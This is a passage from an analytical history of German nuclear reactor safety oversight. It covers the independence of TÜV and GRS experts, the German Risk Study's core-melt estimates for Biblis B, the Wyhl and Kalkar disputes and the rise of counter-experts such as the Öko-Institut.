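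The second team closed the suggestion about engineers, along with 22 of the other 24 suggestions and all six recommendations from 2019. Its reasons for closing the one about engineers were fairly thin. Parliament had amended section 23 of the Act in December 2020 to require adequate staff and money for the authorities. The government had studied its future staffing needs. The federal ministry had hired some more people with an engineering background and had advertised a job asking for one. But a legal duty to have enough staff does not ensure that engineers can be found, and the team called finding them "a continuous challenge". It closed the suggestion partly because it was confident the work would be finished in due time.

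Still, the two reviews count in the system's favour. Experienced regulators from other countries looked at how the German authorities use their expert organisations, and the 2019 team made no recommendation or suggestion on that subject. If ministries had been signing whatever the TÜVs sent them, some of the people interviewed would probably have revealed it. The reviews are weaker evidence on whether the opinions were correct, because interviews and a site visit would be unlikely to uncover a faulty calculation deep in a long TÜV opinion.

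### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Germany never tested its arrangement against one in which operators hire their own assessors. The best experimental evidence on that choice comes from a very different field, industrial pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential for pollution had to submit regular environmental audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these rules for some factories and compare the results over two years.

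The trial covered 473 factories, about half of them randomly assigned to the treatment group. Factories in that group were randomly assigned auditors, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings sat just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors were making them up. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a limit when it did not. The factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, although the trial had not changed the limits.

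The Gujarat study is strong evidence that assessors whom the client picks and pays can become systematically dishonest, and that new rules can correct much of this within two years. It does not show that appointment and payment alone made the difference, because Duflo and colleagues also changed the checking and the auditors' incentives, and the factories that got one change got nearly all of them. The repeat measurements may well explain much of the improvement, since an auditor who invents a number risks being caught when someone measures the same chimney again soon afterwards. Germany has only some of these safeguards. The ministry picks the TÜV and handles the money, but nobody assigns experts at random, and a TÜV can stay with a plant for decades.

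A reactor offers fewer chances to do that, because nobody can measure whether a cooling system would survive an earthquake that comes once in many thousand years the way they can measure how much dust a chimney emits. The same reform would also have had less dishonesty to remove in Germany, since Gujarat's auditors were faking simple readings and there is no comparable evidence that TÜV engineers invented theirs.

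A second expert can redo a calculation. A state ministry could have picked one in twenty TÜV opinions at random and had another organisation repeat the work from the original documents, without telling the TÜV in advance which ones it would pick. If each repeat cost as much as the original, this would have added about 5% to the cost of expert opinions.

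## GRS and the German Risk Study

The federal government could have used GRS to repeat a TÜV's calculations from scratch, because GRS develops its own computer codes for reactor accidents. In its best-known project, the German Risk Study, GRS estimated how often the core of a German reactor would melt.

### The merger of 1976

By the mid-1970s the TÜVs had a joint Institute for Reactor Safety, which wrote expert opinions. The LRA, a laboratory at Garching near Munich, did research on reactor control and plant safety. On 26 May 1976 representatives of the federation, the states and the TÜVs approved a merger of the two. The new company, GRS, started work in January 1977 with about 400 people in Cologne and Garching, led by Otto Kellermann and the physicist Adolf Birkhofer. GRS's *The first 40 years* counts this mixture of research and expert opinions among the company's lasting strengths.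 That seems fair, because an engineer judging an emergency cooling system is better off if a colleague down the corridor wrote the code that simulates it.

GRS soon also ran the secretariats of the radiation protection commission, the RSK and the committee that writes nuclear safety standards. From 1978 it managed reactor safety research for the research ministry. GRS could therefore analyse a weakness, prepare the RSK's discussion of it and help administer the money for studying it further. This was efficient, but it left few well-informed people outside GRS to disagree with it.

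GRS gets its income from projects, more than 450 a year according to its *Facts & figures*. GRS's *Company* lists its main clients as the federal environment and research ministries and the federal offices for nuclear waste safety and radiation protection. State authorities, the European Commission and foreign regulators also hire it. The staff has shrunk from almost 500 in 1981 to 440 in 2015 and 355 now. GRS depends on federal ministries for work much as a TÜV depends on its state ministry.

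### The TÜVs as part-owners

The federation and the TÜVs each hold 46.15% of GRS, and Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia each hold 3.85%, according to *Global Research for Safety* by the federal environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium). The federation and the TÜVs each appoint five members of the supervisory board, and the two states appoint one each. The board hires and dismisses the two managing directors and must approve the company's research programmes and financial plans. A parliamentary state secretary from the environment ministry chairs the board.

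GRS's ownership is odd for a body that gives second opinions. When federal officials doubt a state's decision, they may ask GRS to check what a TÜV has told the state, and GRS then has to assess the work of one of its owners. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia each own part of GRS too, although it helps the federal government check them.

Because GRS is non-profit, the TÜVs can't draw dividends from it. No single TÜV appoints half the board. If every member of a full board has one vote, the TÜVs and the federation would each need both states' votes to outvote the other. A TÜV that wanted GRS to soften a particular opinion would have trouble getting its way through the board, and many people would notice the attempt.

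The more likely harm is that some work never gets proposed. A managing director of GRS who thought of repeating a random sample of TÜV opinions would have to put the programme to a board on which the TÜVs hold five of the twelve seats, and he might well suggest something else. The TÜVs also have a commercial reason to prefer that GRS do research rather than compete with them for work from the states. A second opinion from GRS is still worth having, but in a dispute about a TÜV's own mistake, the federal ministry would do better to ask a body that no TÜV partly owns.

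### Why Germany wanted its own risk study

In a licensing procedure, engineers show that the safety systems can cope with a list of accidents the plant has to withstand. Probabilistic safety analysis covers what this procedure leaves out, namely how often those systems would fail and what would happen if they did. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, better known as the Rasmussen report, was the first full analysis of this kind for nuclear plants.

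Germany's research ministry ordered a counterpart to the American study in the spring of 1976. German reactors had different safety systems from American ones, and population density was about ten times the American average nationwide and about three times the American figure near the plants. The results of the first stage, Phase A, came out in August 1979. An American edition, GRS's *German Risk Study* (1981), describes the method in detail.

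GRS coordinated the work under Birkhofer's scientific leadership. The nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe calculated how radioactivity would spread and whom it would harm. TÜV Norddeutschland evaluated operating experience, and TÜV Rheinland worked on the model of evacuation and other protective measures. Nobody could analyse every German plant in such depth, so GRS chose Biblis B, a pressurised water reactor in Hesse that had started up in 1976, and treated it as representative of 25 reactors at 19 sites.

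For GRS, the risk *R* was the sum of all possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability:

*R* = *y*₁ × *w*(*y*₁) + *y*₂ × *w*(*y*₂) + …

Here *y* is the size of a consequence, such as the number of deaths in a year, and *w*(*y*) is its probability. By this measure, an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years counts as much as one that kills a single person every 100 years.

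To get the probabilities, the analysts started with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and estimated how often it would happen. They then drew an event tree, which splits into success and failure branches at each safety function the plant needs. If the reactor shuts down, for example, the tree might next split on whether the emergency pumps start. Each path through the tree is one possible accident. The analysts calculated its frequency by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along the path.

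A fault tree supplies the probability at each branch. It works backwards from the failure of a whole system to the combinations of broken valves, dead batteries and human mistakes that could cause it. An "and" in the tree means several parts must fail together, and an "or" means one is enough.

For paths that end with a melted core, the analysts calculated whether the containment (the steel vessel around the reactor circuit) would hold, and how much radioactive material would escape if it failed. They then used a model of weather and population to estimate the radiation doses from the release and the deaths and illness those doses would cause.

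### A small leak at Biblis B

One accident, a small leak in a pipe of the reactor's cooling circuit, dominated the results of Phase A. The reactor shuts down automatically, but the fuel goes on producing heat, and high-pressure pumps have to replace the lost water. The escaping water can't carry away all the heat because the leak is so small, so the steam generators have to remove the rest.

The operators also had to cool the plant by about 100°C an hour. If they were too slow, the pressure would stay too high for the pumps to deliver enough water, and the storage tanks might run dry before the plant could switch to its low-pressure pumps, which recirculate water from the bottom of the containment. At Biblis B, one operator had to do this cooldown by hand, following the manual while a shift supervisor watched.

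GRS took the frequency of such leaks from the American study: 2.7 × 10⁻³ a year, or 2,700 in a million years of operation. It estimated that the crew would fail to prepare the cooldown in 1.6% of cases. Failures of the feedwater supply and steam valves added about 0.3%, and faults in the injection pumps made up most of the rest. Altogether the plant would fail to cope with 2.1% of these leaks:

2,700 × 0.021 ≈ 57 core melts per million years

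All accidents together would have caused 86 core melts per million years (8.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year). The small leak therefore accounted for two thirds of the total, and that one manual task for half. If all 25 reactors had been like Biblis B, Germany could have expected a core melt about every 465 years, but not every core melt would have caused a large release.

This is the best argument for the method. A licensing engineer would have found four separate emergency cooling trains at Biblis B and been rightly impressed. The event tree showed that the crew could lose the core even with most of that equipment working. It also showed that the remedy was to automate the cooldown.

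The operator, RWE, did so. Ten years later, in the second stage, GRS put the frequency of leaks with a cross-section of 2 to 12 square centimetres at 2,800 per million years, almost the same as before. But the chance that the plant would fail to control such a leak had dropped to 0.11%, which gives about three uncontrolled accidents per million years. Larger leaks still classed as "small" added only about one more. Some of the improvement came from more realistic assumptions about how much cooling the core needs, but most came from changes to the plant.

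### Phase B and the hour before the core melts

Phase B ran from 1981 to June 1989. Twenty firms and institutions took part, and the research ministry paid the full DM 34.4 million cost. The English summary, GRS's *German Risk Study Nuclear Power Plants Phase B* (1990), contains the new figures for Biblis B.

| Events per million years of operation | Phase A | Phase B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents the safety systems fail to control | 86 | 29 |
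| Core melts | 86 | 3.6 |
| Core melts at high pressure | not analysed | 0.45 |

In Phase A, GRS had assumed that every accident beyond the control of the safety systems would melt the core. In Phase B, it found that the crew would usually have at least an hour to respond. The drop from 86 to 3.6 therefore has two parts. Better equipment and, to a lesser extent, better analysis cut the number of uncontrolled accidents to a third. Emergency measures by the crew (accident management) then cut the number of core melts by another factor of eight.

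About 70% of the uncontrolled accidents involved a failure to get water into the steam generators. Once the supply stops, the generators boil dry in about 20 minutes. In GRS's calculation, the crew has until the end of the first hour to open the steam relief valves. This lowers the pressure enough for water to flow in from the feedwater tank, or for a fire pump to push it in. If that fails, the crew can open valves on the reactor circuit itself. Steam escapes into the containment, the pressure falls, and the high-pressure emergency pumps can refill the reactor.

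GRS assumed that the crew would succeed 99 times out of 100 wherever it could use both routes. That is a high success rate to expect from people who have just lost several safety systems at once, and RWE was still working out the instructions when GRS finished the study. But even a much lower success rate in the largest group of accidents, the operating disturbances that begin without a leak, would leave the total well below 29 core melts per million years. If crews failed one time in ten in these accidents, the total would rise from 3.6 to about 4.9. If they failed half the time, it would be about 11.

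Opening the valves was also meant to lower the pressure in the reactor circuit before the core could melt. Without emergency measures, almost 98% of uncontrolled accidents would have left the circuit at high pressure. If the core melts in that state, the reactor vessel can burst and immediately threaten the containment. At low pressure, the containment has a much better chance of holding for days, even if the core melts.

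### Estimates of harm

In Phase A the analysts also estimated the radioactive cloud's effects on the people under it. Unlike the Americans, they assumed that the risk of cancer rises in strict proportion to the dose, however small, so in their calculations tiny doses to millions of people added up to a considerable number of deaths. Volker Hauff, the research minister, wrote in his preface that late deaths could be spread over a large area, half of it outside Germany.

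He also wrote that the German and American results agreed within their margins of error, and that the accident risk was relatively small compared with other everyday risks. A terrible accident can count as a small risk because the formula multiplies its harm by a very small probability. But someone living near Biblis might reasonably care more about how bad the accident would be than about the product of the two.

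In Phase B, GRS estimated how much radioactive material would escape but did not repeat its calculation of deaths. If the containment failed early and badly, at least half of the iodine, caesium and tellurium in the core would escape. If it held for several days and the crew then vented it through filters, about 0.2% of the iodine and less than a millionth of the caesium would escape. So whether an accident became a regional disaster or mainly a loss for the owner depended mostly on the containment. But GRS could not say how often each kind of release would occur, because it could not estimate the loads on the containment well enough.

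Even the leading explanation of how a containment might fail changed in ten years. In Phase A, GRS assumed that a steam explosion in the reactor vessel could break the containment, and it expected hydrogen to burn off steadily as it formed. By Phase B, new experiments had made a steam explosion of that size look extremely improbable, and GRS worried instead about core melts at high pressure and about burning hydrogen.

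The Greens in the Bundestag asked the government why Phase B had "risk" in its title when it did not estimate harm. *Deutsche Risikostudie Kernkraftwerke, Phase B* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1989) contains their 41 questions and the government's replies. The government replied that the two phases belonged together and that the worst case had not changed since Phase A. In answer to another question, it conceded that the newest health models would probably predict more deaths from the same release, partly because they covered unborn and newborn children. The Greens had the stronger argument, because Karlsruhe had already built the new models, and rerunning the old releases through them would have given the public a more accurate estimate of deaths.

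### What the numbers left out

GRS openly admitted most of the method's weaknesses. It wrote that nobody can prove a risk study complete, and that analysts can only search systematically and learn from experience.

Phase B showed that a risk study can leave out a major source of risk. In its first years, Biblis B had sometimes lost its main feedwater supply and its main route for removing heat at the same time. In Phase A the analysts treated this as an early problem that would not last and left it out. In Phase B they used operating data from 1980 onwards and found that it was the largest single contributor to uncontrolled accidents, at 6.7 per million years.

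According to the Deutscher Bundestag paper, events that GRS had not examined in Phase A made up just over 40% of the Phase B total, or about 13 per million years. The Greens asked whether Phase A had underestimated the danger. The government said no, because the new total was lower than the old one. But RWE had improved the plant in between, so the lower total does not show that Phase A's estimate was high enough. Adding the 13 to Phase A's total of 86 gives 99, and the true correction was probably larger, because the 13 applies to the improved plant. Phase A's estimate was therefore too low, though perhaps not by much.

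Common-cause failures are harder to estimate. Suppose each of four emergency pumps fails once in 100 attempts, and one is enough to cool the reactor. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in 100 million attempts. But if one failure in twenty has a cause that hits all four, such as a bad batch of oil, they will fail together once in 2,000. The result depends almost entirely on that one-in-twenty share, and there is little data to estimate it from. GRS drew on more than 1,000 reactor-years of experience from many countries and still found only a few common-cause failures. At Biblis B, common causes accounted for about half of the failures to control a loss of coolant.

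Human error raises a similar problem. Half of the Phase A total depended on the estimate that crews would fail at the cooldown 1.6% of the time. If the true figure had been 5%, the total would have doubled. The analysts also dealt mainly with operators who fail to do something the manual requires. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, five months before Hauff presented Phase A, the operators had cut back the emergency cooling because they misread the state of the reactor. An event tree includes a mistake like that only if somebody thinks of it. GRS replied that many everyday mistakes, such as bad maintenance, already show up in the failure statistics for pumps and valves. This is true, but those statistics don't cover a crew that misunderstands a rare accident.

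Averages can also hide large differences in risk. To explain risk to its readers, GRS used the example of pneumonia, which killed about 24 in every 100,000 West Germans in 1976. The rate was about 50 times as high among people over 65 as among children. Similarly, a national figure based on Biblis B is a poor guide to the risk of an older plant with fewer safety systems. In Phase A, GRS defended using Biblis B on the ground that all the plants had to meet the same licensing criteria. In Phase B, it warned that its results could not simply be transferred to other plants.

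The Greens also complained that the headline results had no error ranges. The government answered that GRS had analysed the uncertainty in the frequency of uncontrolled accidents, but not in the emergency measures, because GRS could not yet evaluate them fully. The figure of 3.6 core melts per million years, the most reassuring number in the study, therefore had no error range.

When research minister Heinz Riesenhuber presented Phase B, he said that Biblis B was three times safer than before, referring to the fall from 86 to 29 uncontrolled accidents. This comparison is easier to defend than either number, because if GRS was too optimistic about common-cause failures in both phases, part of the error cancels out. Ian Wall of the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, made a related point in his foreword to the translation of Phase A. He thought such a study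 was useful for finding the accidents that dominate the risk, not for its "bottom line".

### The Öko-Institut's part

In his 1979 preface, Hauff asked critics to send in their comments and said he wanted sceptics of nuclear energy to take part in Phase B. Some did, including the Öko-Institut, which is listed under its formal name, Institut für angewandte Ökologie, alongside Siemens, RWE and two TÜVs. It was unusual in the early 1980s for a German ministry to bring its opponents into a reactor study, and Hauff deserves credit for it.

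But that round of research finished at the end of 1984. The ministry then asked GRS to complete the study, and the list of subcontractors for this last stage includes TÜV Norddeutschland but not the Öko-Institut. TÜV Rheinland's publishing house published the full report, GRS's *Deutsche Risikostudie Kernkraftwerke Phase B* (1990), which names GRS as solely responsible for the content. So the critics could contribute research, but GRS drew the overall conclusions. A signed chapter of dissent would have been easy to add and would have shown readers which numbers the two sides disagreed about.

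The Greens' sharpest complaint in 1989 was that GRS had given the plant credit for equipment it did not yet have. This was partly right. GRS counted improvements that RWE had firmly promised, and the government said that those for steam generator leaks were by then in place. The equipment for the emergency measures was not yet installed. The government replied that GRS had shown by calculation that the measures would work, that its estimate of the crew's success was preliminary, and that RWE was making the technical preparations. Giving credit for planned equipment is acceptable in a research study, but not in a press conference about how safe the plant is today.

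### Changes to plants and rules

The study's effect on the hardware is easier to judge than its probabilities. Besides the automatic cooldown, Biblis B got a way to restore power from the grid if the emergency diesels failed. It also got water-level indicators in the ring-shaped space around the containment, where a large leak of river water could have disabled the safety injection pumps in just under 15 minutes. The designers of the Konvoi plants, the last series of German reactors, also used results from the study. By the end of 1989 the operators of all German plants had installed, or were installing, systems to relieve pressure in the containment after a core melt.

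Fear after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also contributed to these changes. But the RSK drew on early Phase B results in its safety review of all German plants, completed in November 1988, and set a timetable for the emergency measures. Probabilistic analysis later became a regular part of the safety reviews held every ten years, alongside the older kind of safety case.

The study established GRS's reputation among engineers. L. F. Franzen of GRS told a conference that only the American and German risk studies counted as milestones. Franzen was not a neutral judge, but Wall, who was outside GRS, thought the German team had probably carried out an in-depth review of the American work while adapting it. The research ministry also chose GRS to lead the risk study of the Kalkar breeder. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, GRS published a report by June that reached a circulation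 of more than 50,000, and its staff answered several thousand questions from journalists and the public.

Opponents of nuclear power were less impressed. In 1989 the Greens asked whether the government would replace the people mainly responsible for the risk study, and the government saw no reason to. But GRS later got a managing director from the other side of the argument, Lothar Hahn of the Öko-Institut.

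## Wyhl, Kalkar and the rise of counter-experts

When GRS started work in January 1977, critics of nuclear power had some scientists on their side, mostly at universities, but no organisation that could critically examine a reactor's safety case for them. They later gained one, the Öko-Institut, during a dispute over Wyhl, a village of fewer than 3,000 people on the upper Rhine.

### Fifty experts in Freiburg

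In January 1975 the economics ministry of Baden-Württemberg granted the first partial licence for a reactor at Wyhl. The applicant belonged to Badenwerk, a regional electricity company. According to an account by opponents, reprinted by German History in Documents and Images, both the economics minister and the state premier, Hans Filbinger, sat on Badenwerk's supervisory board. The opponents describe the licensing hearing as a show trial and complain that the official in the chair rejected a charge of bias against his ministry, told an agitated farmer to hand in his notes in writing and sometimes switched off the microphones. They were hardly neutral about him, but if they were right about the two board seats, villagers had good reason to distrust even an excellent expert opinion commissioned by that ministry.

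Four municipalities and several residents sued, and protesters occupied the building site for nine months. The case came to trial in Freiburg two years later. The hearings took 13 days, ten of them on evidence, and the judges worked through 100 topics and heard 50 experts. Dietmar Kuhnt, an electricity industry lawyer who later ran RWE, reported these figures as a warning in *Rechtskontrolle technischer Großprojekte* (1981).

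GRS supplied many of the experts in trials of this kind. Its joint head, Adolf Birkhofer, wrote in the introduction to GRS's *Sicherheitsbehälter von Kernkraftwerken* (1979) that more than 20 employees had taken part as experts in the cases on eight plants. The critics relied on academics who had studied reactor safety on their own initiative, published on it and then shared what they knew at hearings and in court. Winter describes this development in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (2013), partly from his own experience as counsel in nuclear cases.

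In March 1977 the Freiburg judges revoked the licence. They agreed with the plaintiffs on only one point, that the reactor pressure vessel might burst. This thick steel vessel holds the core and its cooling water. If a pipe breaks, the emergency pumps can replace the lost water, but if the vessel tears open, it may no longer hold water. Fragments could also break the containment. The judges therefore required a concrete mantle around the vessel. Engineers had already designed such protection for a reactor that the chemical company BASF wanted to build at its Ludwigshafen works.

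Supporters of the licence argued that good steel, careful manufacture and regular inspection made a burst so unlikely that the designers did not have to plan for one. Experts could disagree about this because they had so little evidence. No reactor vessel of this kind had burst, but few had existed, and even 1,000 reactor-years without a burst would still be compatible with a true rate of three bursts per 1,000 reactor-years. To get a much lower figure, an expert had to argue from boilers and other pressure vessels, or from the physics of cracks. Both methods depend on judgements about how closely one vessel resembles another. In the same spring, a court in Würzburg decided that the reactor at Grafenrheinfeld in Bavaria did not need burst protection.

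Part of the trouble was that lawyers and engineers described risk differently. Lawyers needed a yes or no, which an engineer could not honestly give. Birkhofer observed that what a lawyer calls "humanly impossible" might for an engineer have a probability of one in 100,000, and that stating the number makes the event seem possible after all. It is possible, and if the figure were per reactor per year, 25 reactors running for 40 years each would have about a 1% chance of one such event.

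### The appeal judgments

The state government and the operator appealed to the higher administrative court in Mannheim. By early 1981 that court had spent at least another 19 days on evidence, and Kuhnt expected more. In March 1982 it restored the licence because it found that the Freiburg judges had demanded too much.

An essay published by the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, praised the Freiburg judges for saying that the state may not take even a calculated risk with the lives of bystanders. The Constitutional Court's Kalkar decision of August 1978 made that position harder to defend, because it accepted that some residual risk remains. After that, the plaintiffs had to show that the authority had no good reason to dismiss the possibility of a burst, since showing that a burst was conceivable was no longer enough.

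The Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for such cases, rejected the plaintiffs' final appeal on 19 December 1985. It held that the executive is responsible for investigating and assessing risks, including choosing between conflicting scientific views. Judges may check whether the authority investigated thoroughly and avoided arbitrary assessments, but they may not substitute their own assessment. Under this rule, a court that heard 50 experts could no longer use their testimony to set its own design requirements, such as a concrete mantle.

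In 1981 Kuhnt had argued that neighbours should be able to sue only over dangers, and that precautions against remoter risks were a matter for the public as a whole. Otherwise, he wrote, the courts would end up asking how safe is safe enough, with no legal standard for answering. The judges of 1985 did not follow him on who could sue. According to Winter, they held that neighbours have an individual right to nuclear precautions, which is unusual in German environmental law. They also required authorities to consider dissenting scientific opinions as well as the mainstream view.

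Counter-experts therefore had to convince the ministry, or at least make themselves impossible to ignore, before it granted the licence. The courts judge a licence by the state of knowledge on the day it was granted, so even an excellent study published later is of little use to the plaintiff.

The licence for Wyhl had survived, but the reactor was never built. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the state government called the project politically unenforceable and gave it up. The experts who had defended the pressure vessel had won in court without persuading the villagers.

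### The founding of the Öko-Institut

To raise money for experts before the appeal began, the opponents sold "legal protection bonds", which were really donation receipts, for between DM 5 and DM 500. Nußbaum-Jacob reproduces one in *Ein ungehorsamer Polizist schreibt Geschichte*. Hans Weide, a police officer who later refused to lead the eviction of the protesters, sold DM 2,500 worth to colleagues in the riot police. According to the text on the back of a DM 20 bond, the money was for scientific opinions, lawyers with experience of nuclear law and the private plaintiffs' court costs. The organisers expected a bill of at least DM 100,000.

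Supporters could order more bonds from the Öko-Institut in Freiburg. People from the Wyhl campaign, including lawyers and scientists, had founded the institute in November 1977, eight months after the first judgment. At first it was funded mainly by members' dues and donations. It was tiny compared with GRS and had no mainframe computer or accident codes of its own. But it could read the other side's documents closely and find outside specialists for particular questions.

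The people who provided this money expected opinions against the plant. The bond promises opinions that will "support and secure" the population's claim to protection, and it ends with a call for no nuclear plant in Wyhl or anywhere else. A counter-expert who reported that the pressure vessel was perfectly safe would have disappointed the people who had paid for the report, so counter-experts had the same sort of reason as Gujarat's pollution auditors to please whoever was paying. One difference is that everyone in the Mannheim courtroom knew who was paying the plaintiffs' experts and why, and the other side had every opportunity to attack their work.

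Birkhofer objected to demands that authorities appoint "critical and independent" experts, because such demands implied that the existing experts were uncritical and biased. He thought the high standard of German reactor safety refuted that implication. He also wanted every expert to have sound scientific training and suitable experience in the field.

Birkhofer's demand for experience is reasonable, but in the 1970s engineers could usually get experience with reactor vessels only by working for a manufacturer, an operator, a TÜV, GRS or a state research centre. If courts and ministries had applied his test strictly, they would have heard competent experts, but nearly all of them would have helped to build or approve reactors. His appeal to the high safety standard also does little to support his position, because in 1978 the main evidence for that standard was the judgement of the same experts.

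Winter overstates the opposite view when he calls GRS the energy industry's main think tank, because GRS belonged to public bodies and the TÜVs, not to the power companies. His remark is still evidence of how GRS looked to lawyers who met its employees in court, where those employees regularly supported the licence.

Courts were also a poor forum for many of the critics' arguments. According to Kuhnt, plaintiffs often argued that nuclear power was superfluous, too expensive, a burden on later generations, or the first step to a police state guarding plutonium. The judges would not consider whether Germany needed the electricity or could get it from another source. Kuhnt concluded that opponents were using lawsuits to attack a political decision. He was probably right, but in 1977 all the big parties supported nuclear power, and a lawsuit was one of the few ways to make a government answer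 a technical argument in detail.

### The Gorleben hearing

In 1979 Ernst Albrecht, the Christian Democratic premier of Lower Saxony, gave the critics such an opportunity without a lawsuit. He had to decide whether his state would accept a huge waste centre that the electricity companies wanted to build at Gorleben. The plans included a repository in the salt dome underneath and a plant for reprocessing spent fuel, which means dissolving the fuel in acid and extracting the plutonium and uranium. His government invited an international group of critical scientists to review the plans, and then had them argue their case in Hanover against scientists who supported the project.

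The physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker chaired the hearing, which ran from 28 March to 3 April 1979. Unlike at Wyhl, the critics could prepare properly and spoke as experts rather than as objectors, and Albrecht, who would take the decision, listened to much of the hearing himself.

The Three Mile Island accident began on the first day of the hearing, and a few days later a very large demonstration against the project filled the centre of Hanover. Both events make it hard to tell how much the arguments themselves achieved.

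The hearing had no power to decide anything, and no vote took place. In May, Albrecht announced that he agreed with the supporters that a reprocessing plant could in principle be built and run safely. But he advised the federal government not to pursue it at Gorleben, because the political conditions were missing. Investigation of the salt dome was to continue.

Albrecht did accept a technical objection to the design. The plans provided for large pools of spent fuel that depended on continuous active cooling, and he asked for storage that would remain safe without it. This is better evidence of the critics' influence than the political retreat, because protest alone could have caused the retreat but was much less likely to produce an objection about cooling.

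The electricity companies later took the reprocessing project to Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where a more familiar group assessed it. According to GRS, it formed a working group with the Bavarian TÜV and a state-funded radiation research organisation in 1982. Protests at Wackersdorf grew large and at times violent, and the companies stopped construction in May 1989. Winter attributes the end of reprocessing in Germany to protest, economics and a changed political landscape, and does not list better technical advice as a cause.

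### Two studies of the Kalkar breeder

Also in 1979, the Bundestag set up an inquiry commission on future nuclear energy policy, made up of members of parliament and outside experts from both camps. It compared a future with breeders and reprocessing to one without them and recommended putting off the choice. It also called for a study of the risks of the half-built breeder at Kalkar. The commission did not think one team could settle the matter, so it wanted critics to carry out a parallel study with public money.

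The research minister gave the main study to GRS. The critics worked as the Forschungsgruppe Schneller Brüter (fast breeder research group), in which the Munich physicist Jochen Benecke played a leading part. Both teams finished in 1982. By early 1981, Kuhnt noted, the builders had already constructed DM 2.4 billion worth of plant, while a lawsuit over the first partial licence was still at an early stage of appeal.

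The two teams disagreed most about an accident in which a burst of energy is released inside the reactor vessel, which has no close counterpart in an ordinary German reactor. In a pressurised water reactor, the cooling water also sustains the chain reaction, so the chain reaction stops if the water is lost. A fast breeder is cooled by liquid sodium, which the chain reaction does not need. If the sodium boils in the middle of the core, the power can rise. Molten fuel can also collect more densely than the designers intended, which can raise the power again very quickly and cause the burst.

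GRS treated this accident as one branch in a larger analysis and used the methods of the German Risk Study to estimate how often it would happen and whether the vessel and the containment would hold. It concluded that, within the accuracy of the analysis, the breeder's risk corresponded to that of a pressurised water reactor. The critics did not accept that anyone understood the accident well enough for such a comparison. In their view, GRS could not justify its upper limit for the energy release and so could not say how likely the containment was to fail.

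This disagreement can have a large effect on the estimated risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both teams agree the core will be destroyed once in a million years. If the containment fails in one out of 100 such accidents, a large release will occur once in 100 million years. If nobody can rule out that it fails in half of them, a large release could occur once in two million years, or 50 times as often. Operating experience could not settle the disagreement, because there had been hardly any relevant accidents. The answer depended on computer models of melting fuel and on how much confidence each team had in them.

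GRS also appeared to have a conflict of interest. One of its partners was the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, which had developed the German breeder. Karlsruhe had relevant knowledge that was available in few other places in the country, but a finding that the breeder was unacceptably dangerous would have discredited much of the centre's work. The critics, by contrast, had little access to the developers' tools, and several had opposed the project for years.

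The exchange did not persuade either camp. The Bundestag had reserved the right to decide whether the breeder should operate, and it lifted that reservation in December 1982, two months after a change of government in Bonn. Members who already had an opinion could cite the study that supported it, GRS's if they voted for the breeder and the critics' if they voted against it.

The reactor was finished in 1985 but never ran. North Rhine-Westphalia's government, which had turned against plutonium technology, withheld the operating licence despite a federal instruction, and the research minister ended the project in March 1991. Neither study can therefore be checked against an operating record.

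The commission would have learned more if it had made the teams fill in the same table, with a range and supporting evidence for how often the core is destroyed, how much energy is released and how often the containment fails. Readers could then have seen whether the teams disagreed about one number or twenty. Instead, each side wrote a separate report, which left most of this work to members of parliament.

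### Opponents on the government's payroll

A group in Bremen also published a long objection to Phase A of GRS's study of Biblis B. The research ministry took this seriously enough to pay GRS for a formal reply, *Kritik der »Stellungnahme zur "deutschen Risikostudie" der Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit (GRS)«* (Danzmann 1981).

Official commissions followed, beginning with the Öko-Institut's part in Phase B. After Chernobyl, Benecke and his colleagues received a commission to look for weaknesses in three reactors in North Rhine-Westphalia. They proposed improvements but doubted that all of them would be worth the money. Today the Öko-Institut is one of the federal ministry's regular expert organisations.

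Counter-experts probably improved the decision at Gorleben, because Albrecht took up an objection to the design that the project's own experts had not pressed. After Wyhl, authorities had to deal with dissenting opinions, so somebody had to write opinions good enough to need an answer. It is harder to find a reactor that became safer because of a counter-expert. The concrete mantle at Wyhl was never built. No German pressure vessel ever burst, but that would be expected whether the critics were wrong about the vessel or were right and the chance of a burst was one in 10,000 a year.

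Licensing at Wyhl was political before any counter-expert appeared in court, because members of the state government sat on the supervisory board of the company that wanted the licence. People who complain that counter-experts politicised expertise therefore have the order of events wrong. The critics made the politics visible, but they also made it easier to choose experts for the answers they would give, and both sides did so. Winter himself describes the industry's habit of commissioning favourable opinions as similar to what the critics did, but with more money.

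The worry that official work tamed the critics has some basis. An institute that depends on ministries for income has a reason not to annoy them, just as a TÜV with a framework agreement does. If it has written an opinion on a plant for the authority, it can hardly then represent the neighbours against that authority. Villagers who want a counter-expert have to find another one, and few of the new ones will have read a confidential safety report or seen how a ministry reaches a decision.

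But without ministry contracts, the Öko-Institut would have had less influence. Donations of DM 20 could pay for an appeal, though probably not for decades of work on reactor materials and accident codes. A critic who reads the full documents under a ministry contract is usually more useful to people living next to the plant than a freer critic who reads only the public summary. This holds only as long as the ministry publishes the critic's opinion. If it doesn't, the neighbours don't benefit, and the ministry can still claim to have consulted its critics.

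### Courts and secret attack scenarios

The courts remained restrained after 1985. In February 2008 a court dealing with the Biblis reactors still referred to the Wyhl judgment when it explained the limits of its review to the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rülle-Hengesbach. By then, however, the hardest cases concerned deliberate attacks, such as terrorists flying an airliner into a hall full of spent fuel.

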